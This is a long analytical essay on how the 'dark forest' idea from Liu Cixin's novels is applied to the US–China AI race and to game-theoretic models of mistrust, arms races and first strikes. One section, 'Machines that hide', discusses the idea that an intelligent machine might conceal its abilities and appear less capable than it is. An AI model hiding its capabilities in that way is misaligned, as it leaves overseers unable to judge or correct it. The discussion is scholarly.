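Only the American half of the mistrust the article describes is really a chain of suspicion. By its account, Chinese leaders understand American attitudes fairly well and dislike them, so more openness from Washington would do little to calm them. The article also compares working out what Chinese leaders think to reading the minds of Trisolarans. The comparison fits poorly because Trisolarans cannot hide their thoughts.

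The wiretap suggestion shows how high a standard the article sets for trust. It treats distrust as a single question about what a government ultimately wants, and reasonably concludes that nobody can answer it. But two governments can make an agreement about a particular weapon without settling that question, as Washington and Moscow did in 1987. The article suggests, half-seriously, that both countries put their spare energy into exploring space, but they already distrust each other's satellites.

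### Riley's "dark model theory"

*The Dark Forest of AI Cooperation* (Chris Riley, 2026), published in late July in the newsletter AxR Lab, is the most direct Western application of Liu's theory to AI. Riley, who calls himself a persistent optimist, begins with the case for sharing. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and one country's use of the model doesn't limit another's. Shared safety tools benefit everyone, and governments have pooled money for expensive research before, as at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

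He nevertheless doubts that states will share their most powerful AI, and explains why by rewriting Liu's two axioms and two concepts as a "dark model theory":

1. Security is the primary need of a state.
2. A state's security depends, or people think it depends, on continuous growth in AI capability. The key inputs, such as chips and rare earths, are things that one country can use only at another's expense.
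3. Chains of suspicion: even a country that is inclined to share its AI will find it hard to share with one that won't share back.
4. Technological explosion: many people believe that AI will eventually become better than humans at improving AI (recursive self-improvement).

From these premises, Riley argues that if one country uses what another shares but keeps its own advances to itself, it might gain an insurmountable lead. States therefore have a reason to withhold their technology and undermine one another's progress. He sees signs of this in the American response to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The response included accusations that Moonshot had built K3 by distillation, which here means training it on the outputs of another model, Anthropic's Fable.

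The fourth premise is the best of the adaptations. Riley is sceptical that self-improving AI will arrive, but points out that the theory only requires people to believe it might. This makes his argument harder to dismiss than Liu's, which requires technological explosions to be real. In the novel, the possibility of an explosion makes even a backward neighbour frightening, whereas in Riley's version the country to fear is mainly the one that develops self-improving AI first.

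His third premise uses Liu's term but describes a different problem, free-riding. A country that was certain its rival would never share anything back would have an excellent reason to keep its models to itself, even with no doubt about the rival's intentions. Free-riding has milder remedies than are possible in the dark forest. Two countries could share a little at a time, and each could stop if nothing came back. Liu's civilisations can't experiment like this, because the first mistake may kill them.

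Replacing survival with security also weakens the theory. States often accept slightly less security in return for something else they want, such as trade, but a civilisation can't give up a little of its survival, because it either survives or it doesn't. So Riley's premises can explain why states hoard AI, but they don't show that states must attack each other over it.

Kimi K3 also fits Riley's theory poorly. Moonshot had promised to publish the model's weights the day after his essay came out, so a Chinese company was about to give away something his theory predicts countries will guard. A defender could plausibly reply that a company slightly behind the leaders loses little by this and may gain users, but then openness depends on who is ahead, and the theory needs a premise about that. China had also just launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries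 joined. Riley sees it as a deliberate counter to Western interests and expects it never to have global legitimacy.

Riley's one exception to his pessimism is machine consciousness. He argues that dark forest thinking requires "something worth shooting over", and that being first to establish that a machine is conscious would be more of a burden than a prize. If a conscious machine deserved moral consideration, its owners would be less free to use it as they liked. Riley therefore proposes an international programme to study consciousness in humans and machines. Participants would agree on how to measure consciousness, and on what to do if a machine passes a certain threshold, before anybody has to decide in a hurry. His precedents are CERN, whose founding document rules out military work, and the ITER fusion project, in which China, Russia and the United States all take part.

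Riley admits that some countries might refuse to recognise a conscious machine because of the cost. He answers that people built human rights institutions even though some governments were bound to violate those rights. A more serious difficulty is that consciousness research may produce something worth competing for, because Riley himself says the improvements that would make a machine a serious candidate for consciousness, such as better abstraction, could be useful in their own right.

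His exception may also be too narrow. If the test is that a rival's success wouldn't hurt, some safety research passes too. An American laboratory loses very little when a Chinese one learns to control its own AI agents, and may well be safer as a result. Riley lists safety tools among the things worth sharing, but he later calls governance "neutral at best" as a basis for cooperation.

### Two arguments for cooperation that do without Liu

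*The Code War* (2026), by the US Air Force officer Emanuel Prodan in Small Wars Journal, also treats science fiction as a warning about the AI race, but it does not draw on Liu. Prodan uses *Terminator* to warn about robots in the wrong hands and *Alien* to warn about companies that escape government control. He describes the rivalry as a security dilemma, in which the United States is afraid to slow down because China might quickly overtake it.

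Riley draws a pessimistic conclusion from similar incentives, but Prodan wants the United States and China to regulate AI together because he fears AI itself more than he fears either country. He thinks the two countries are racing to build an intelligence that neither understands and that neither will probably be able to control, so the winner might have little left to rule. The hunters in Liu's forest have only each other to worry about. A threat to all of them would give them a reason to cooperate that the novel leaves out.

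Prodan also sees an opportunity for the two countries to agree on rules. In his account, they have time because China has the infrastructure for advanced AI but lacks the chips, while the United States has the chips but lacks the infrastructure. He is less clear about how they would reach an agreement. He says any pause would leave either country vulnerable, and that private companies have put AI on every smartphone, whereas states kept nuclear weapons to themselves. He suggests using an AI to keep the other systems in check, which assumes somebody can build one that both governments trust.

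By June 2026 Ferguson wanted to slow the AI race he had once welcomed. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) calls for détente between the superpowers based on AI arms control, and he bases much of his case on how American AI looks from Beijing. Anthropic had built Mythos, a model that could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software, and China had nothing like it. The company had also urged the US government to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and the Pentagon was promising an "AI-first" fighting force. Ferguson thinks Xi could reasonably suspect the Americans of planning to act while they were ahead, and might move first by taking control of the waters around Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. He adds that China might not even need to invade, since it could begin by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's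 imports.

This is Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack, and it is much closer to the chain of suspicion than anything in the 2020 column. Ferguson now asks what Chinese leaders think Americans intend, whereas in 2020 he asked only what Chinese leaders intended. His main comparisons are with the nuclear rivalry of the late 1950s and early 1960s and with the Mafia families of *The Godfather*. He has no direct evidence that Beijing is considering such a move, but infers the fear from China's position and from an article in which the minister of state security called for special protection of "national strategic assets".

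### Machines that hide

Writers who borrow Liu's idea of concealment tend to apply it to machines. Bogna Konior, a media theorist at NYU Shanghai, uses Deng's advice about hiding one's strength as an epigraph in *The Dark Forest Theory of Intelligence* (2025), but her subject is the nature of intelligence. According to The Philosophical Salon, she has also written a book called *The Dark Forest Theory of the Internet*.

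She starts from the Trisolarans' discovery that humans can think one thing and say another. She argues that if human intelligence consists partly in choosing what to reveal, the best-known thought experiments about AI leave something out. In an extract that her publisher, Urbanomic (2023), released before the book, she discusses Alan Turing's imitation game and John Searle's Chinese Room. Both concern a computer that converses fluently, and she says both assume that its answers are the best it can do. She suggests that an intelligent computer might have reasons to appear unintelligent, and asks why it would communicate its intelligence at all.

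Konior overstates the contrast a little. The machine in Turing's game wins by passing for a human, and Turing suggested that it should make deliberate arithmetic mistakes to avoid detection. Still, her question adds a difficulty that the novel's hunters don't face. If a model can hide its abilities, a government may misjudge its own AI as well as its rival's.

*A Dark Forest of ASIs* (2025), a post on the blog Continuations, suggests that superintelligent AI systems might limit the resources they gather to avoid attracting attacks from one another. *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an economics discussion paper, returns to Liu's original setting and argues that any advanced civilisation humans meet will probably be an artificial intelligence and a threat to humanity's existence. Among other measures, it recommends developing AI faster as a precaution.

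### What they borrow and what they recommend

What these writers take from Liu is a poor guide to what they advise.

| Text | What it takes from Liu | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Ferguson, 2020 column | The whole forest, as a portrait of Chinese thinking | Accept a cold war and compete in AI |
| Herrington, on QOSHE | Suspicion, sudden progress, competition for resources | Strategists should read the novel |
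| Lowy Institute | Suspicion | Put rival energies into space |
| Riley | Sudden progress, competition for resources; "suspicion" in name | Study machine consciousness together |
| Small Wars Journal | Nothing | Regulate AI together |
| *The Dark Forest Theory of Intelligence* | Concealment | Ask why a machine would reveal its intelligence |

None of the texts about states recommends a first strike, although Liu's argument leads to that conclusion. Ferguson quotes the passage about the armed hunter and then recommends a technology race, which in the novel would probably get a civilization noticed and destroyed. Riley comes closest when he says that countries have an incentive to sabotage each other's progress, but he regrets this and looks for an exception.

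The blogger Noah Smith (2024), in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, doubts that the theory works even in space. He is a fan of the trilogy and thinks the hypothesis makes good science fiction, but he doesn't think it makes much sense.

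## How can suspicion grow between two sides that both want peace?

Economists and political scientists have taken the fear at the centre of the dark forest seriously since the 1950s, though Smith may be right that the idea makes little sense as an account of the universe. They have studied when two sides that both want peace might arm or attack anyway. In their models this can happen, but under narrower conditions than Luo Ji's explanation suggests.

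*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) distinguishes three ways a government can be ignorant about its rival. Mistrust is doubt about what the rival wants or can do, misperception is imperfect knowledge of what it has done, and misunderstanding is doubt about what it believes. A satellite photograph can correct a misperception about what the rival has built, but it does not show why the rival built it. The chain of suspicion begins with mistrust, and each further link is a misunderstanding because it concerns what the other side believes.

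### Schelling's burglar

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, described a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun, and meets an armed burglar. Both want the burglar to leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot. Schelling asked whether this could happen to two people who both reasoned correctly. He wrote the paper for the RAND Corporation and included it in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*.

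Wilson (2019) recounts in *Keynes Goes Nuclear* that up to a third of America's nuclear bombers were on fifteen-minute alert by late 1957, and that a news agency had reported that some took off after radar operators mistook birds and meteorites for an attack. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, imagined that American bombers launched by mistake might meet Soviet bombers over the Arctic, and that each side's crews would conclude that war had begun.

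Schelling first considered listing the probability that side B really wants to attack side A, that B thinks A wants to attack, that B thinks A thinks B wants to attack, and so on. He gave this up because no rule produces these probabilities. People would have to guess each one separately, and they have the time and stamina for only so many guesses.

So he designed a game in which the only source of fear is a known chance that each side will attack irrationally, through madness or by accident. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim, and a simultaneous attack is worth nothing to either. If each side has a 20 per cent chance of attacking irrationally, holding back is worth 0.64 on average and attacking 0.4, so both hold back. If the chance is 80 per cent, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. The tipping point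 is 50 per cent, above which attack is certain. If the chance is lower, the risk of attack stays at its original level.

Schelling had been looking for fears that build on one another, but he found none in this game. Two calculating players who know the original risk can see whether it is large enough to make either of them attack. If it isn't, they have nothing to fear beyond the original risk.

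Schelling found that the spiral returns if people act out of nervousness. The householder's fright makes him a little more likely to shoot, the burglar notices and grows more frightened, and this frightens the householder further. A calm government can behave the same way if it relies on an imperfect alarm. A more sensitive alarm misses fewer real attacks but produces more false warnings. When one side makes its alarm more sensitive, it becomes more likely to "retaliate" by mistake, which gives the other side a reason to make its own more sensitive too. Both would be safer with less sensitive alarms, but neither can see what instructions the other has given its officers. Schelling suggested that it might make sense for the richer side to pay to improve its enemy's warning system.

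### The assurance game

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) retold Rousseau's story of a group of hunters. If they all stay at their posts, they will catch a stag and eat well. Any of them can leave to chase a rabbit, which he likes less than stag, but then the others go hungry. Nobody wants to leave, but a hunter who suspects that someone else will leave has a reason to go himself. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or an assurance game.

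The table shows the same game for two countries that can each hold back or race. The payoffs are those that *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) uses for peaceful states. Country A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| A races | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

Both countries do best if both hold back. But if A expects B to race, A should race too, since racing would give it 0 and holding back would give it −1. With these numbers, A should hold back only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. If misplaced trust gave A −9 instead of −1, A would have to be at least 90 per cent sure that B would hold back.

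Jervis thought that the harm a side would suffer if its partner let it down drove the security dilemma more than anything else. A hunter who will starve unless he eats today will probably chase the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. Countries are usually in less danger than the hunter. Jervis quotes Adam Smith's reply to a friend who feared that war would destroy England: "there is a great deal of ruin in a nation." After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait until a hostile power on the Continent had shown its intentions. Austria had strong neighbours on all sides and could not wait, so it claimed a right to interfere in other countries' politics.

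Leaders act on how much danger they think they are in, and they may disagree about how much that is. When Americans argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. The two groups could have disagreed about the programme even if they had agreed completely about Soviet intentions.

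Governments can also overlook the outcome they would like best. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, and it favoured building. It did not mention the possibility that neither would.

### Following the chain link by link

If two countries both knew they were playing the game in the table, they should be able to agree to hold back. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) asked what happens when each is only nearly sure of this. A simplified version of their model is small enough to work through by hand.

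Two countries decide at the same moment whether to race. Racing has a cost, which includes whatever else the country could have done with the money. Each country knows its own cost, but knows only that its rival's is between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A country that races while its rival holds back gains 0.1, before subtracting its cost. A country that holds back while its rival races loses 1. If neither races, both get 0.

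Suppose a country thinks there is a probability *q* that its rival will race. On average, racing brings it 0.1(1 − *q*) minus its cost, and holding back brings it −*q*. It should therefore race if its cost is below

0.1(1 − *q*) + *q*

If a country is sure that its rival will hold back, *q* is 0, and it races only if its cost is below 0.1. One country in ten has a cost that low and will race whatever it expects its rival to do. The other nine would prefer that nobody raced, but they know there is a 10 per cent chance that their rival will race regardless. Setting *q* to 0.1 in the formula raises the threshold to 0.19. A country with a cost of 0.15 wants nothing from its rival, but it now races to protect itself.

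Its rival can work this out too, so the chance of a race is really 0.19, and the threshold rises to 0.271. Another round takes it to 0.344. Each round adds another "they think that we think" to the chain. After *n* rounds, counting the original 10 per cent as the first, the chance that a country races is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. That chance passes 90 per cent at the twenty-second round and approaches 100 per cent. In 81 per cent of pairs neither country is aggressive, yet both race, and both would have been better off if neither had.

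If the loss from misplaced trust is 0.6 instead of 1, the chance that a country races rises from 10 per cent to 15, 17.5 and 18.75, but never above 20. It settles at the same level even if each country starts out certain that its rival will race. A country with that belief should race only if its own loss from racing is below 0.6, so the true chance is 60 per cent, not 100. Repeating the reasoning lowers it to 40 per cent, then 30, then 25, and eventually 20.

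| Loss from misplaced trust | Chance that a country ends up racing |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 91% |
| 1 | 100% |

The losses below 1 fall outside Baliga and Sjöström's own model, in which every country would race if it were certain that its rival would. With a loss of 0.6, four countries in ten would rather let a rival get ahead than race, so fear that the rival will race cannot lead them to do the same.

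So how far suspicion spreads depends on how much a country would lose by trusting wrongly, as Jervis thought. Making aggressors rarer is a less reliable remedy than reducing that loss. If the gain from racing alone were 0.01 instead of 0.1, only one country in a hundred would race whatever the other did. But if misplaced trust meant a loss of 1, every country would still end up racing, after more rounds of reasoning. If the loss were 0.6, only about 2 per cent would. Liu's survival axiom puts his civilisations at the bottom of the table, where the loss from misplaced trust is largest.

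But the 100 per cent result also depends on how costs are distributed among countries. In every round, some countries must be only slightly less inclined to race than those that have just decided to. Suppose a tenth of countries had a cost of 0 and the rest had a cost of 0.8. The threshold would rise from 0.1 to 0.19 and stop there, because the remaining countries' costs would all be above it. Under Baliga and Sjöström's general rule, the "multiplier condition", fear spreads to everyone if, for any given cost, the share of countries below it multiplied by the loss is at least as large as that cost.

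For suspicion to spread, both countries must also be unsure of each other. Suppose both know that A's cost is 0.5. A 10 per cent chance that B is aggressive is not enough to make A race, and B knows this. Unless B is in fact aggressive, both can hold back. Baliga and Sjöström also found that exchanging messages beforehand can sometimes stop the spread, even though the messages are free to send.

Real leaders are unlikely to reason through twenty-two rounds. If both stopped after the fourth, each would have about a one in three chance of racing. This is somewhat reassuring, but frightened people can assume the worst without any of this reasoning.

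The countries in this model also meet only once. In *Arms Races and War*, Balsgaard (2016) let them play repeatedly, so that a country that arms today can expect its rival to arm tomorrow. The fear of starting a race then works against the fear of falling behind, and he suggests this may be why so few countries have built nuclear weapons. He also found that cooperation becomes less likely if more countries refuse ever to arm, because an aggressor can arm against them without provoking a response.

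### Two civilisations in a computer

*Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) simulates two civilisations in space. Each one's technology grows slowly, then quickly, then levels off, but they differ in starting age and speed of growth. Better technology lets a civilisation see and strike further. At each step, one civilisation is picked at random and can attack, hide or do nothing. An attack on a weaker civilisation within range always succeeds, and the victim loses 1 point and has its technology sent back to the beginning. Neither civilisation can see exactly how advanced the other is, and hiding makes a civilisation look less advanced than it is.

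Kuusela and Roy varied how much the civilisations minded attacking and how deeply they reasoned. "Selfish" civilisations neither gain nor lose by attacking, while "weakly universalist" ones lose 0.1 points per attack, which represents moral reluctance. A level 1 civilisation assumes that the other acts at random. A level 2 civilisation assumes that the other is a level 1 reasoner, so it has to consider what the other wants and believes.

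When attacking brought a reward, about half of all actions were attacks, because the stronger civilisation attacked on nearly every turn. Among selfish civilisations the share was about a quarter, and reluctant ones rarely attacked. The selfish civilisations' attacks don't suggest much hostility, because attacking made no difference to their score and the stronger one seemed to choose at random, attacking on roughly half its turns.

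In the most relevant experiments, a weaker civilisation might soon overtake a stronger one, a small-scale version of Luo Ji's technological explosion. A selfish stronger civilisation always attacked. A reluctant one that reasoned at level 1 expected its rival to act at random, so it attacked more often the surer it was that it would be overtaken. At level 2, the reluctant civilisation never attacked, because it recognised that an equally reluctant rival would gain nothing by attacking a neighbour it had already overtaken. This deeper reasoning led to peace as long as each side knew how the other felt about attacking.

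Kuusela and Roy then stopped the civilisations from knowing each other's attitudes. Both were still reluctant, but each thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the other was selfish. When the stronger one was most confident that the other would overtake it, it attacked in 14 to 23 per cent of runs. The margin of error is almost 25 percentage points, so the exact numbers mean little, but there had been no attacks when the attitudes were known. The weaker civilisation, which had almost never hidden before, now hid in 30 to 50 per cent of runs.

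Reasoning about a rival's motives makes this fear possible, because a level 2 civilisation can predict that a selfish neighbour will attack once it is stronger. Doubt about motives brought the attacks back at level 2. But the paper's title overstates its results. Kuusela and Roy ran the last experiment only at level 2, so they cannot show that shallower reasoning would have been safer, and reluctant civilisations at level 1 had already been attacking out of fear.

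The simulation's set-up also makes attacking unusually attractive. The civilisations cannot communicate, each knows where the other is, and a strike on a weaker target arrives at once and never fails. Kuusela and Roy conclude that alliances such as the United Nations are essential for peace. That may be true, but their simulation cannot test it because it has only two players and no alliances.

### How peaceful countries might recognise each other

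In these models, neither side can learn much about the other's intentions by watching what it does. *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (Kydd, 1997) allows for such learning. Its countries are either "security seekers", which only want to be safe, or "greedy" states, which want what others have. Each is unsure which kind its rival is and what its rival thinks of it. When the rival starts to arm, a country that knows it has frightened the rival can attribute the weapons to fear, but one that believes the rival has no reason to be afraid will take them as a sign of greed.

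Other scholars had often blamed psychological bias for this kind of growing suspicion. Kydd showed that a build-up can reasonably make others more afraid even when nobody is biased. A rival can also learn from a state's decision not to arm. A state that only wants security can hold back to show this, and a greedy state will be less willing to copy it, because it would give up a chance to take what it wants. Kydd found that weak states, and states to which racing and war would do great harm, are especially likely to hold back in this way.

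A peaceful gesture has to involve some risk, though not too much. A concession with no military value proves nothing, because a greedy state would make it too. Baliga and Sjöström cite Hitler's 1935 agreement to limit the German fleet to 35 per cent of the size of Britain's as a peaceful message from a leader who had no intention of keeping his word.

Kydd's model divides countries into distinct kinds, whereas in Baliga and Sjöström's they differ by degrees. Fear therefore does not spread in Kydd's model as it does in theirs, and if greedy states are rare enough, security seekers have no reason to arm. Real governments probably do differ by degrees, which favours Baliga and Sjöström's model. But that model leaves out the years that governments spend watching one another before making a decision.

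Yoder and Haynes describe a later model of Kydd's in which two countries meet twice, with more at stake the second time. Peaceful countries have the payoffs in the first table, while hostile ones would rather exploit a trusting rival (2) than cooperate with it (1). The stakes of the first meeting must be high enough that a hostile country would rather exploit its rival immediately than act friendly and wait for the second meeting, but low enough that a peaceful country isn't afraid to cooperate. Kydd proved that some level of first-meeting stakes always satisfies both conditions, however little the two countries trust each other.

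But when trust is low, the right level is easy to miss. Suppose each country thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the other is peaceful. With the payoffs above, the first meeting must be worth between 40 and 67 per cent as much as the second. If the chance is only 10 per cent, the range narrows to between 20 and 25 per cent, and a diplomat would need great luck or very good information to hit it.

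Yoder and Haynes tested the model by having people play it in a laboratory. As Kydd had predicted, peaceful players were best at identifying one another when the first round had intermediate stakes. But they cooperated much less often than he had predicted, and even in the best conditions many peaceful pairs ended up competing. Low initial trust also made cooperation substantially harder, whereas in Kydd's theory it only means the first step should be smaller.

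## Does it follow that one should strike first?

Luo Ji's hunters shoot on sight, which goes much further than failing to cooperate. Smith thinks Liu goes wrong by making extermination the rational policy for everybody. Earlier science fiction writers, such as David Brin, had suggested that civilisations might hide because one or more of the others could be exterminators, which Smith finds sensible. Smith describes the difference as being afraid of "Space Hitler" versus deciding to become him.

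### Hiding is easier to justify than shooting

changkun, who revised the formal reconstruction in September 2026 and checked its proofs by computer, found much the same split. A civilisation that broadcasts may gain something from contact, and it saves the cost of hiding. But others are more likely to find it, and some of those that find it will try to destroy it. If extinction is bad enough, even a slightly higher risk of it outweighs anything contact could bring. This argument for silence needs only a few hostile civilisations and some advantage in keeping quiet. It works without any chain of suspicion.

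Shooting is harder to justify because it is dangerous too. In changkun's game, two civilisations have found each other and nobody else is involved. One that waits will die if the other strikes and the strike succeeds. One that strikes will die if its own shot fails, which gives away its position, and the return shot succeeds. Suppose that any strike succeeds with probability *q*, and that the other side will strike with probability *r*. The risks of dying are then

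waiting: *r* × *q*

striking: (1 − *q*) × *q*

Leaving aside the cost of the weapon, a civilisation should strike only if *r* is larger than 1 − *q*, meaning that the other side is more likely to attack than the civilisation's own strike is to fail. If nine strikes in ten succeed, an estimated chance of attack above 10 per cent is enough to justify striking, but if only three in ten succeed, the estimate has to exceed 70 per cent.

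The severity of extinction doesn't affect this comparison, because both courses risk it. That is a problem for the most natural defence of Luo Ji, that a civilisation with everything to lose should strike first to be safe. Giving more weight to extinction makes the weapon's cost matter less, but it can't lower the threshold below 1 − *q*.

Suppose one civilisation in ten will strike whatever happens. If fewer than 45 per cent of strikes succeed, waiting is safer for the other nine. Between 45 and 90 per cent, peaceful civilisations can still hold back if they expect each other to, but striking is the better choice for one that thinks a peaceful neighbour has an even chance of striking. Game theorists call such a choice *risk-dominant*. Above 90 per cent, peaceful civilisations can no longer hold back. An earlier version of changkun's derivation claimed that any threat would grow along the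 chain of suspicion until attack was certain. The revision withdraws this claim because, as in Baliga and Sjöström's model, the result depends on how readiness to strike is distributed among the players.

In this game, a successful strike also rules out any reply. Luo Ji gets around that rule and saves Earth by wiring his bombs to go off if he dies, so that killing him would trigger the broadcast.

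### When messages mean nothing

Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, come closer to defending a first strike. They first argue that signals alone can't produce meaningful communication. People can learn an unknown language by watching what its speakers do as they talk, but two civilisations exchanging radio signals across light years can't watch each other. This is a worse obstacle than the one Luo Ji describes, where civilisations can understand each other's messages, as Ye Wenjie understands the Trisolaran warning, but have no reason to believe them.

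Their paper includes a Cold War game between the United States and the Soviet Union in which war is risk-dominant, and they extend it informally to humans and aliens. In that version, each side knows the other exists, either could destroy the other, and there are no witnesses. Neither can make itself understood to the other, so fear pushes both towards attack.

They still hesitate to recommend a first strike. Harvey Dam (2026) of the University of Utah, whose *First Attack, Final Offensive* compares sixteen treatments of the question, notes that they say the conclusion that humans should strike first "might be premature". They advise secrecy more firmly, regarding contact as an underestimated risk to human existence and an alien civilisation's location as information too dangerous to spread.

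Brian Koberlein's *Place Your Bets* (2023) describes Steven Firth's 2023 reply to this kind of reasoning. Firth thinks the players are trapped only because both put safety ahead of reward. He argues that any civilisation able to build advanced technology must have learned to cooperate, so both sides should expect to gain a great deal from contact. But under Luo Ji's survival axiom, safety does come first. The Trisolarans also cooperate very well with one another while planning to take Earth.

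Jebari, writing with Andrea Asker, later reached a more peaceful conclusion by adding civilisations to the game. *Saved by the Dark Forest* (Jebari and Asker, 2024) argues that finding one civilisation nearby would suggest that there are many more undetected ones, and that if so many exist, something must be stopping them from attacking. The paper doesn't say what that is, and it need not be fear of retaliation. If both parties to a first contact reasoned this way, neither would expect an attack or have a reason to launch one.

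A believer in the dark forest could accept that many others exist but explain their survival differently. They may have survived because nobody has found them, in which case a neighbour lost that protection when it was discovered. The argument also depends on both sides drawing the same reassuring inference, and neither could confirm that the other had, because of the silence that worried Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis.

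### Who does the shooting?

Smith doubts that civilisations could hide, because space is almost transparent. He estimates that seeing a one-centimetre detail on a world ten light years away would take a telescope array the size of Saturn's orbit, but large structures, or machines that give off a lot of energy, would be far easier to spot. Astronomers are already considering using the sun's gravity as a lens, which might show mountains and oceans on planets around other stars. If the most powerful civilisations followed Luo Ji's advice, they would search every star and destroy whatever they found, without waiting for anybody to broadcast. Humans still exist, which suggests to Smith that no civilisation is doing this.

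A comment on the forum page *What do you think of the Dark Forest theory?* similarly argues that malicious aliens that expand through space would have no reason to wait for a message before striking.

One reply is that Earth's radio signals have been travelling for little more than a century, so only a civilisation within about fifty light years could have heard them and sent something back by now. This explains why nobody has attacked Earth for broadcasting, but it is a weak answer to Smith's point about telescopes, because Earth had life for billions of years before anyone built a radio, and a distant observer could in principle have noticed it.

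Smith also asks who would be left to exterminate others if fear made everyone hide. But a civilisation can attack and stay hidden if nobody can trace the attack. Lane argues in *Self-Preservation and Information* that an alien civilisation would seek to preserve itself and acquire resources whatever its ultimate goals were. Either aim would give it a reason to watch its neighbours without revealing itself.

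One attacker is enough to destroy an exposed civilisation. *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* (Navarro and Pereau, 2026), which Dam summarises, models episodes from the novels as games. In one, Earth and Trisolaris know about each other and know that there may be others. Revealing one's position invites destruction, so staying hidden is best whatever the other does. In another, many civilisations learn of the same exposed planet, and each can attack it anonymously. This is a *volunteer's dilemma*, in which everyone wants a job done but would rather someone else did it. As the number of civilisations grows, the chance that at least one attacks approaches 1 − *c*/*v*, where *c* is the cost of a strike and *v* is the value of the planet's destruction to each civilisation.

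Suppose the drawbacks of a strike to the attacker are a tenth as large as the benefits. In the standard version of the game, if only two civilisations know about the planet, each attacks with a probability of 90 per cent. If 101 know about it, each attacks with a probability of only about 2 per cent, but the planet is still destroyed about nine times in ten. So the dark forest can be nearly as deadly even when almost every civilisation in it holds back.

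That is a good answer to Smith's question, but it assumes much of what Luo Ji set out to prove. It assumes that every onlooker already wants the planet gone badly enough to strike if nobody else will. It also assumes that nobody can retaliate, because the attack is anonymous. Even under these assumptions, Navarro and Pereau's statement that "a world-killer will always emerge" is too strong, since the probability never reaches 100 per cent.

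### Somebody might be watching

Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with Aliens?*, does not assume that an interstellar attacker would remain anonymous. The title refers to mutually assured destruction, and the paper draws on the Cold War, when two hostile powers could each destroy the other and even had a rationale for a disarming first strike. An interstellar attacker must identify its target, hit it, destroy it completely, and be sure that no other civilisation, perhaps one it has never detected, will respond. Korhonen multiplies the probabilities of these four conditions. Even if the attacker is 95 per cent sure of each, the chance that all four hold is only 81 per cent, which leaves a 19 per cent risk of punishment.

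Someone who takes the survival axiom seriously should find that figure alarming, because the attacker would be accepting a roughly one in five chance of retaliation to remove a neighbour that might never have harmed it. Korhonen thinks that even irrationally aggressive civilisations could probably be deterred. But the 95 per cent is an assumption, and an attacker that was 99.9 per cent sure of each step would face a risk of only 0.4 per cent.

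Yu et al. (2015), in *The Dark Forest Rule*, keep the dark forest metaphor but advise against striking first. They advise a civilisation to conceal itself from unknown risks and, when it discovers another civilisation, to reduce contact with the outside rather than watch or destroy the other civilisation. If a hunter shoots a child, they warn, "other high-level hunters may search for the shooter".

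In one of changkun's simulations, a hundred civilisations inherit two habits from earlier survivors, whether to broadcast and whether to strike whatever they find. One in ten is hostile and always strikes. Strikes succeed 70 per cent of the time, and any strike may reveal the attacker to everybody else. In each of twelve runs, broadcasting fell from 70 per cent of civilisations to 5 per cent or less, as one would expect from the argument for silence. But the habit of striking also fell, to 2 per cent or less, even though under the two-player formula, striking is the safer bet once its chance of success passes 45 per cent.

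The formula failed because it assumes that each side has found the other. In the simulation, most victims didn't know that their attacker existed, so killing them removed very little danger and revealed the attacker. Striking persisted as a strategy only when changkun made 30 per cent of civilisations hostile, let 95 per cent of strikes succeed and made every strike invisible to third parties. Even then, a majority of the non-hostile civilisations adopted it in only four of the twelve runs.

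Dam discusses two models that Kwan Hong Tan published in September 2026. The first is a Bayesian game between two civilisations, in which the one that receives a signal strikes if its suspicion of the sender passes a threshold. Tan deliberately leaves out third parties, so the threshold depends only on the two civilisations. The second is a simulation in which civilisations enter and leave a bounded galaxy, and an attack makes nearby observers more hostile. The attacker ignores that effect and worries only about retaliation from a target that survives. Tan found that a dark forest develops under some conditions but not all.

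### Dam's strangers

Of the sixteen treatments Dam picked by hand, ten assume that all the players are known. These include Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis's game, Tan's Bayesian model and the simulation by Kuusela and Roy. The other six include unseen civilisations, but only in informal arguments, in simulations, or in games where strikes and replies arrive instantly. Dam warns against generalising from this count to the wider literature.

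Dam models a civilisation that can never be sure it has found everyone nearby. The civilisation has located one neighbour, which it can strike, cooperate with or leave alone, and it wants to survive for as many time steps as possible. Strangers it hasn't observed may attack it, help it or strike the neighbour, and their actions may depend on its choice.

Dam's main example should be the easiest case for striking first, because the neighbour is certain to attack. The example has three steps, and the neighbour attacks from the second one on. The civilisation has a 90 per cent chance of surviving any step in which it isn't attacked. Each attack by the neighbour has a 99 per cent chance of destroying the civilisation, and each strike by the civilisation has a 90 per cent chance of destroying the neighbour.

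If the civilisation leaves its neighbour alone, it is certain to exist at the start of the first step, has a 0.9 probability of surviving to the start of the second, and has a probability of about 0.01 of surviving to the start of the third. These add up to 1.91 expected steps. If it strikes, its chance of reaching the third step rises to 0.73, and the total is 2.63. With nobody else around, striking therefore adds 0.722 expected steps.

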